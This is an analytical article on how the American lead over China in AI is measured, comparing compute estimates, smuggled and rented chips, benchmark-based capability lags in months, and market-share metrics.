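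In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that America's whole edge in AI rests on computing power. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. He also reports that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. If a country's supply of chips grows more slowly than that, it will find each generation of models harder to train.

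Compute also limits what a country can do once it has a good model. Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips, made this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones on tests that year and thought this would matter less than people feared. Companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, and the rest goes to experiments and running finished models for users. Heim compared compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many and has little room to try out new ones.

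Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, China has 10, and a frontier training run takes 5. Both countries can train models that get the same test scores, but the United States then has 95 units left for everything else and China has 5. The equal scores don't reflect this 19-to-1 gap in remaining compute, which is nearly twice the 10-to-1 gap in total compute.

Heim suggests thinking of AI systems in use as employees. He argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can put about ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. This assumes that a task takes the same amount of compute in both countries, so more efficient Chinese models would narrow the difference.

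A large gap does not show that the controls caused it. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese labs, particularly startups, to limited capital as well as export controls. But McGuire writes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly because the Chinese companies can't get the chips to fill them. Both explanations could be right, since Chan was talking particularly about startups and McGuire about large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

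The AI Futures Project, which published *Why America Wins*, tentatively estimated that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without export controls. At that price, a fixed budget buys about 63 per cent as much compute. The controls would then account for a factor of only 1.6 in a tenfold gap, though their effect could be much larger if companies can't get enough chips at any price.

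### From chips to compute

To calculate a compute gap, an analyst multiplies the number of each type of chip in each country by that type's performance, adds up the results, and divides the American total by the Chinese one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, applies this method to every kind of chip its research found in China. These are four of the largest groups.

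| Chip | Number in China | H100-equivalents | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |

The H20s outnumber the 910Cs by more than two to one but supply less than half as much compute.

Peak speed is a rough guide to a chip's usefulness because a chip does no work while it waits for data from its memory. This matters especially when a model is answering users. The H20 has slow arithmetic but fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving a finished model, although its value in the table is 0.15. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, compares Nvidia's B300 with the newest Huawei chip, the Ascend 950DT, at assumed prices of about $40,000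 and $20,000. Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two tie on memory bandwidth per dollar.

Training also depends on how fast chips exchange data and how well the software keeps them busy. Huawei links 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness. But Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented. They also cite tests by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which Huawei's 910C reached about 60 per cent of the performance of an Nvidia H100, well below its rated performance.

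The choice of measure can affect how the gap between the US and China appears to change over time, as well as its size. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The gap could therefore hold steady in H100-equivalents while changing a lot in the number of agents each country can run.

### Smuggled and rented chips

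Analysts also have to decide whether to count a chip toward the country where it is located, the country of its owner or the country of its user. The choice makes a large difference to China's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes both and estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025.

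| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up indictments and press reports of missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of cases come to light, and got a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market vendors by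 the volume each seemed to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

This agreement and the rough agreement with ChinaTalk offer only limited reassurance, because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch took much of its model of the Chinese market from the same work.

Renting is generally legal, because the controls cover selling chips but not giving customers remote access to them. It is also harder to count, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, though the upper figure is a bound, not a likely value.

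ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could do much large-scale training on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Other reports suggest that distance is a minor obstacle. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data.

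In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't share their numbers until they had finished, though the second warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI systems as a lower bound, because they can count only the systems they can verify.

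### Why published gaps differ

Published figures for the American advantage in computing power range from about threefold to more than a hundredfold. Barath Harithas gives the lowest in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The highest comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that David Feith cited in testimony in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives one of the most recent, from October 2026.

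| Estimate | Ratio | American side | Chinese side | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 3 | 14.3 million chips at AI labs, cloud companies and data centres | 4.6 million chips: legal Nvidia imports and Huawei's own | Forecast for end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, by location | 7 | 72% of AI compute since 2022 | About 10%, including Chinese-made chips | October 2026 |
| RAND | About 10 | Total US compute | Total Chinese compute | Spring 2025 |
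| Anthropic | About 11 | Compute "America will have access to" | Compute of "China's AI sector" | Forecast, if controls tighten |
| 80,000 Hours | About 16 | US compute | Chinese compute | Late 2026 |
| McGuire | 25 | Nvidia's output in one year | Huawei's output, high scenario | Forecast for 2026 |
| Epoch AI, by output | 26 | Nvidia's output, 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei's output, 880,000 | Estimate for 2026 |
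| Feith | 43 to 111 | US output, 6.89 million B300-equivalents | Huawei's output, 62,000 to 160,000 | Forecast for 2026 |

Harithas's ratio is low mainly because he counted all chips equally, regardless of performance. He notes that the true gap in computing power is larger because American chips are better. He took his data from the research firm SemiAnalysis and left out smuggled and rented chips. He gives the Chinese total as both 4.6 million and 4.8 million, but its parts (2.69 million Nvidia chips and 1.9 million from Huawei) add up to 4.59 million.

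ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of the US lead in computing power. Its count of China's legal imports and Chinese-made chips also comes to about 4.4 million, but these amount to only 1.37 million H100-equivalents because the average chip has less than a third of an H100's speed. American cloud companies held about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. That is nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, compared with Harithas's threefold lead, even though both comparisons count the same Chinese channels.

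Adding ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips lowers the ratio again, to 8.8. If rented chips are counted as China's, and American companies own all of them, so that they are subtracted from the US total, the ratio falls to 5.3. A careful analyst could therefore publish a ratio of 3, 5, 9 or 12 for about the same date.

Anthropic's elevenfold figure is a forecast that applies only if Washington tightens the controls, so it is not evidence of what the existing controls have achieved. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls, attributes the figure only to "one study" and does not specify the year or whether the Chinese total includes rented chips.

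The sixteenfold figure from 80,000 Hours also has no breakdown. The article applies it to the two countries as a whole, but it is higher than any of the ratios calculated above and more than twice the 7.2 implied by Epoch's 72 and 10 per cent. It would be unremarkable as a comparison of leading labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had roughly 10 to 100 times more compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

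The largest ratios compare how much computing power companies produce in a year, not how much each country has. China has more than its own production would suggest because Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent American chips. Output is the better measure for judging the controls on chipmaking equipment, since those controls aim to limit what China can make.

McGuire calculated Huawei's and Nvidia's output of computing power from their published plans for future chips and from estimates of how many they would make. His best-known figures come from his high scenario, in which Huawei makes 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This scenario assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. In his median scenario, Huawei's output is under 3 per cent of Nvidia's and falls to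 1 per cent by 2027. Anthropic repeated the 4 and 2 per cent figures as forecasts without mentioning the assumption behind them.

The high scenario was not far off. Epoch now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, between McGuire's two cases. The conclusion still holds because Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful. Nvidia will make about 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, each with about 6.6 times the compute, for about 26 times the total. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, Huawei produces only 6 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia.

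Neither comparison covers all of either industry. McGuire estimated that Google's chips would add 34 per cent to Nvidia's compute in 2025, and that chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, might add 12 per cent to Huawei's. Including both would lower the Chinese share from 5 per cent, counting only Huawei, to about 4.2 per cent.

Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign parts. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of the company's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and the rest will need older stockpiles, smuggled memory or a slower substitute. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

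### Whether one lab can gather enough chips

Harithas wants to judge the competition mainly by compute, and specifically by whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single lab to match the best American models. He thinks comparing national totals is the wrong approach, and he draws an analogy to nuclear deterrence, which does not require a country to have as many warheads as its rival. Judging a lead this way resembles judging prevention, because whether a Chinese lab has enough compute for a frontier model is a yes-or-no question.

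Harithas believed that China already had enough chips to match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. Heim estimated that replacing 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s with Chinese chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate.

There is little sign so far that China has gathered its own chips on this scale. Blablová and Rahman found the Chinese supply scattered among dozens of developers in 2025, and the training runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a large model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, from November 2026, estimates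 that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

If China centralised all its compute in one lab, that lab would have about as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's total for all of China, including rented chips, is 2.8 million. But OpenAI uses only part of its compute for training, so a Chinese lab could match its largest training run with far less than the national total.

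The usual reply is that the minimum number of chips needed to train a frontier model keeps rising. Harithas himself accepts this. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and he cites forecasts that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030, which would be too many to assemble from smuggled, modified and homemade chips. Heim made a similar point in a ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, when leading systems used around 20,000 chips. He said controls would do little to stop training at that scale but could matter once it took millions.

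The strength of the reply depends on how quickly training runs grow compared with the supply of chips. McGuire puts the growth of training runs at 4.2 times a year, while Epoch finds that the computing power of new chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose a frontier run takes 5 per cent of China's computing power today and China's supply also grows 2.5 times a year. A frontier run would then take 14 per cent of China's computing power after two years, 40 per cent after four, and more than all of it after six.

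By the same arithmetic, American companies would eventually reach the limit too, but about four years later because they have eight times as much compute. Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. If their growth slows to match that of the chip supply, the minimum will stop rising as a share of China's compute, and whether China can meet it will depend on how large that share has become. Harithas also warns that Chinese labs have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that need less compute.

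### Why the ratio can fall while the difference grows

Suppose the United States has 16 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. Over the next year the United States adds 24 million and China adds 4 million.

| | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 million | 2 million | 8 | 14 million |
| One year later | 40 million | 6 million | 6.7 | 34 million |

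The ratio of American to Chinese computing power fell by a sixth, because China's supply tripled while the American supply grew 2.5 times. The absolute difference more than doubled, because the United States added more chips than China did. A critic of the controls could cite the ratio to report that the American lead had shrunk, and a supporter could cite the difference to report that it had grown.

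If R is the ratio of US to Chinese compute and F is China's compute, the difference between the two countries is (R − 1) × F. As long as China's compute does not fall, a rise in the ratio also raises the difference. But the difference can also rise when the ratio falls, as it does here, so the difference is the easier test for a policy to pass in an industry growing this fast.

The better measure depends on what the lead is for. The ratio suits Heim's concern with each country's share of the world's AI work, and the difference shows how many more AI agents the United States could run. Both measures may do little to reassure an official who worries about what a Chinese lab could do with enough compute, because China's supply triples in this example.

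## The gap in model capability, measured in months

A chip has no military or economic effect until someone uses it to train or run a model. Many people therefore judge the American lead by the capability gap between the best US and Chinese models. Analysts express this gap as a difference in test scores or as a lag in months.

The main argument for this measure is that whoever first has a new capability can use it, or prepare defences against it, before anyone else. Anthropic cites Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it against critical American infrastructure.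 Anthropic also expects armed forces to be able to field new AI capabilities within weeks, so even a lead of a few months would leave time to exploit them.

The measure leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run, which is why Heim cared more about compute than test scores. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. It still ranks "intelligence", meaning which country has the most capable models, as the most important part of the competition, because it expects capability to drive adoption too.

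### Who states the lead in months

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", a remark that 80,000 Hours quotes without a date. On 5 October 2026, Jake Sullivan told a Harvard audience that the lead at the frontier was probably "in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

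Sacks and Sullivan estimated the existing lead, while Anthropic has set a target for it. In May 2026 the company wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they tightened the chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. This target is specific enough that a policy could fail to meet it, unlike Sullivan's open-ended aim of 2022.

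Anthropic has a commercial interest in this target because some competing Chinese labs charge far less than it does. In June 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, which ran at less than a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Anthropic describes the current lead more modestly than its target, putting American models "at least several months" ahead, and calls such estimates uncertain.

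### From test scores to a lag

Most published estimates of the lag use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark can't compare models released years apart, because nearly every 2023 model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for 2026 models.

The index assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

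1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from every available result, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

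Epoch AI converts scores into a lag in months by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and counting back to the last date when the leading US model was no better. Models within one point of each other count as equal. The daily lag averaged seven months from 2023 to December 2025, when the dataset ends, and ranged from four months to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The lag has therefore reached the lower end of Anthropic's target only for a couple of months, in early 2024.

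The lag on any day depends heavily on how recently a Chinese lab released a model. The same rule, applied to the scores Epoch AI had compiled by September 2026, gives a lag of 7.1 months on 15 July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it had risen to 5.9 months because no Chinese lab had released a better model since. An advocate could pick a date to suit almost any argument, so an average over many months is more informative than the latest reading.

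### Why an 8-point gap can be four months or seven

A gap in points doesn't convert neatly into a gap in months. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the closed frontier from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes 6.9 months to advance that far, but Epoch reported an average lag of only four months.

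Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Index scores have wide margins of error, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch then counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, so even a model that is probably worse can qualify.

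The measured lag depends on what counts as drawing level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. If the Chinese model has to score higher to count as level, it lags by five months. If scoring higher in only 5 per cent of the recalculations is enough, and Kimi K2.6 does so against Gemini 3 Pro, the lag is a little over four months, measured from 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released the next model to take the lead.

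Epoch found that its average would rise from four months to six if the open-weight model had to score higher. The remaining month probably arises because the frontier moves in steps. A trend line keeps rising between releases, but under Epoch's rule a follower that has caught up counts as level with the leader until the leader releases a better model.

The rule also affects comparisons over time. The seven-month average for Chinese models up to 2025 and the four-month average for open-weight models in 2026 cover similar groups, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading open-weight models are Chinese. But the averages use different tests for catching up, so the difference between them doesn't show that the lag nearly halved. Epoch's own comparison for open-weight models shows the lag growing slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four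 months in early 2026.

### Looking back and looking forward

All of these are backward-looking lags. A government that wants to know when China will match today's best American model needs the forward-looking lag. If the gap is G points, the backward-looking lag is roughly G divided by the leader's rate of progress, and the forward-looking lag is roughly G divided by the follower's. With an 8-point gap and a leader that advances 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 6.9 months. The forward-looking lag is 9.6 months if the follower advances 10 points a year, and 4.8 months if it advances 20.

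The forward-looking lag is less certain because it has to be forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), which a pseudonymous analyst wrote just after Kimi K3's release, estimated both lags. Kimi K3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, giving a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, the analyst estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 and extended the trend of the best Chinese models until it reached that score. The projected date was March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's release, with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, was more optimistic. According to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), he said that his company could match Claude Fable 5 before the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic released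 that model in June 2026, so the forward-looking lag would be less than seven months.

Chinese models have already caught up with older American ones, so measuring those gaps requires no forecast. The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show how long each leading American model stayed ahead of every Chinese one. Some examples follow.

| US model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Months later |
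|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | More than 5.9 |

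Ten American models took the lead between September 2024 and February 2026, and Chinese labs passed them after an average of 6.5 months. Some margins were too small to mean much. Qwen3 Thinking, for instance, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about a tenth of a point. The average leaves out the three later leaders that no Chinese model had passed by September, so it could rise.

### Readings from 2026

The US government makes its own measurements through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a backward-looking lag of six months. CAISI fitted its own index to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Its formula is simpler than Epoch's because it assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty. Each extra 400 points on the index multiplies a model's odds of solving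 a task by ten, so a model that solves half the tasks at a given difficulty would solve 91 per cent of them with 400 more points.

Epoch's scores for the two models are also close, at 152.0 for GLM-5.2 and 153.3 for GPT-5.2. But Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released a month before GLM-5.2, scored 153.6 on the same index, so CAISI's six-month figure may slightly overstate how far behind China was.

An earlier CAISI evaluation shows how much the lag depends on the subject. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. It solved 56 per cent of the tasks on a software engineering benchmark, while Anthropic's Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, solved 67 per cent. But on one set of high school mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84 per cent and Opus 4 scored 67 per cent.

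The most recent figures are harder to trace. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributed to Epoch AI a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The source appears to be Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published. Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as high on an index of cyber capability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. His estimate covers only hacking and related skills, so it is not evidence about the general lag.

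The same article claims that the lag may reach nine months. It starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It then cites reports that the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese customers, that Z.ai had postponed releases for lack of chips, and that DeepSeek was struggling with new defences against distillation. The article concludes that the gap will grow to "an estimated nine months" if those defences slow Chinese labs further. But it doesn't name anyone who made that estimate, and none of the reports, as the article describes them, gives a lag in months. The developments are good reasons to expect a larger lag, but the nine-month figure is a conjecture about the future rather than a measurement.

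### Unreleased models

A lag calculated from release dates compares the models companies have released, which may not be their best. The analyst scaling01 says Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. Counting from that date would add six weeks to the forward-looking lag. The analyst suspected that American labs were also holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty over their hacking and weapons-related capabilities. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may understate the true lag because it relies on release dates.

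Government restrictions can have the same effect. In June 2026, while a Commerce Department order kept Anthropic's two strongest models off the market, Geo News reported that Sacks called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". He put it "just a tick below" Claude Opus 4.8 and level with GPT-5.5. This was generous even for the models then available, since GLM-5.2 was 5.7 points behind Opus 4.8 and 6.7 behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, or about five to six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

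Chinese companies may hold models back too. Anthropic notes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary, and Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking abilities. A measure that covers only open-weight models would date GLM-5.3 too late and miss any model whose parameters the developer never publishes.

### Self-reported scores and public tests

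Developers choose which results to publish. In Moonshot's published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which the model acts through a series of steps), while none tested long documents and very few tested serious mathematics. On Epoch's broader index, Kimi K3 is about level with Opus 4.8 and nearly four points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

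Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI checked this with PortBench, a private test it wrote, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. GLM-5.2 had done much better on the public tests.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
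|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, school mathematics (public) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, software (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

A model's score on a public test can overstate its ability if its developer has trained it on similar questions, deliberately or not. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also reported that a US government study in May 2026 had identified a similar gap. If Ihle is right, most published estimates of the lag are several months too short, because they depend mainly on public tests.

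The difference need not be a sign of cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that companies across the industry, including labs that are doing well, routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It concludes that GLM-5.3's published scores are genuine, but that the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. American developers also train for public benchmarks, so the practice distorts the gap only to the extent that Chinese developers do it more or gain more from it.

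### Saturated tests and gaps of a few per cent

Some comparisons, including Stanford University's annual AI Index, give the gap as a percentage, which usually makes it look smallest. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). Also in June, Hindustan Times put Claude Fable 5 about 17 per cent ahead of GLM-5.2 on a different average of tests.

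A small percentage gap in scores can hide a large difference in capability if the tests are too easy. Suppose two models are 8 index points apart and a benchmark has a slope of 0.2. If the benchmark's difficulty equals the weaker model's capability, the formula gives expected scores of 50 and 83 per cent. On a benchmark 16 points easier, the same two models would score 96 and 99 per cent. Researchers call such a test saturated. Averaging several saturated tests with a few hard ones produces a gap of a few per cent even when the leader is far ahead.

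On a test of work in a computer terminal, China's GLM-5.2 scored 81 and the American model Opus 4.8 scored 85, according to Exame. The gap was wider on long programming tasks, where GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26.

Even a composite index depends on which tests go into it. The analyst scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on a popular index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Kimi K3 was strongest at agentic work and short coding problems, which made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. The analyst considered that index a good guide to everyday usefulness but preferred Epoch's for general capability.

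### When the tests change

Artificial Analysis has also revised its index, so its scores from different months can't safely be compared. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* listed GLM-5.3 at 60 points on a version of the index with nine component tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* put Claude Opus 5 at 63. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

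The American lead over the best Chinese model seems to have grown from about 3 points to 18 in three months, but the index changed in that time. Kimi K3 scored 60 in August, 13 points more than its successor scored in November. Moonshot is unlikely to have replaced its best model with a much worse one, so much of the drop must come from the change in the index. American labs did release stronger models in those months, and the real gap may well have widened, but any increase cannot be measured from these two sets of scores.

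Epoch's index changes as well, because each new result can shift the estimates for older models. In Epoch AI's original dataset, no Chinese model had come within a point of OpenAI's o3 by 17 December 2025, so the lag on that date was eight months. In the scores Epoch published nine months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 had come within a point of o3 by that date, so the lag was about six months. A change of a month or two in the reported lag can therefore come entirely from new test results for old models.

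## Market share and adoption

Many American officials and executives judge the US lead over China in AI by market share, the fraction of sales or use that goes to one country's chips, cloud services or models. They do so because a country can build the most capable model and still have little say in how the rest of the world uses AI if most people abroad use a rival's. They apply the term to at least four things: sales of AI chips inside China, AI infrastructure outside China, the use of models worldwide, and the adoption of AI within each economy. American companies dominate some of these and trail in others, so two officials who both cite market share can reach opposite conclusions about which country is ahead.

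### Why share might matter

The economic argument is that a lead in chip sales can become a lead in technology, because designing a new chip costs about the same however many the company sells. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on a design. If one sells ten million chips, it needs $1,000 from each to recover the cost, while a rival that sells one million needs $10,000. The larger company can charge less or put the difference into its next design.

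Buyers also have reasons to settle on one platform. Developers program Nvidia's chips through the company's own software, CUDA, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. Every new CUDA program gives the next buyer another reason to choose Nvidia. Huawei seems to be responding to this advantage. Chan (2026) told Congress that Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip moves towards compatibility with CUDA, which makes it easier for Chinese developers to switch. A design that most of the world already uses also tends to become the technical standard, because it is the obvious choice, and its maker's products comply from the start.

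### The 80 per cent test

David Sacks, then AI czar, told a conference in Washington on 10 June 2025 that if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won", according to MeriTalk. In Pittsburgh that July, he used the same figure for the market share of American companies. He added that if Huawei had 80 per cent instead, "it means we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

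The administration made this official policy on 23 July 2025 with its AI Action Plan. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), commits the United States to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". It calls leaving foreign demand unmet "an unforced error", because the buyers would turn to America's rivals. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes the plan's reasoning: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". In an executive order the same month, the White House added the aim of reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

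"The metric is market share," Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said at an event in September 2025, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, though Axios considered this aspirational because Chinese use is hard to observe.

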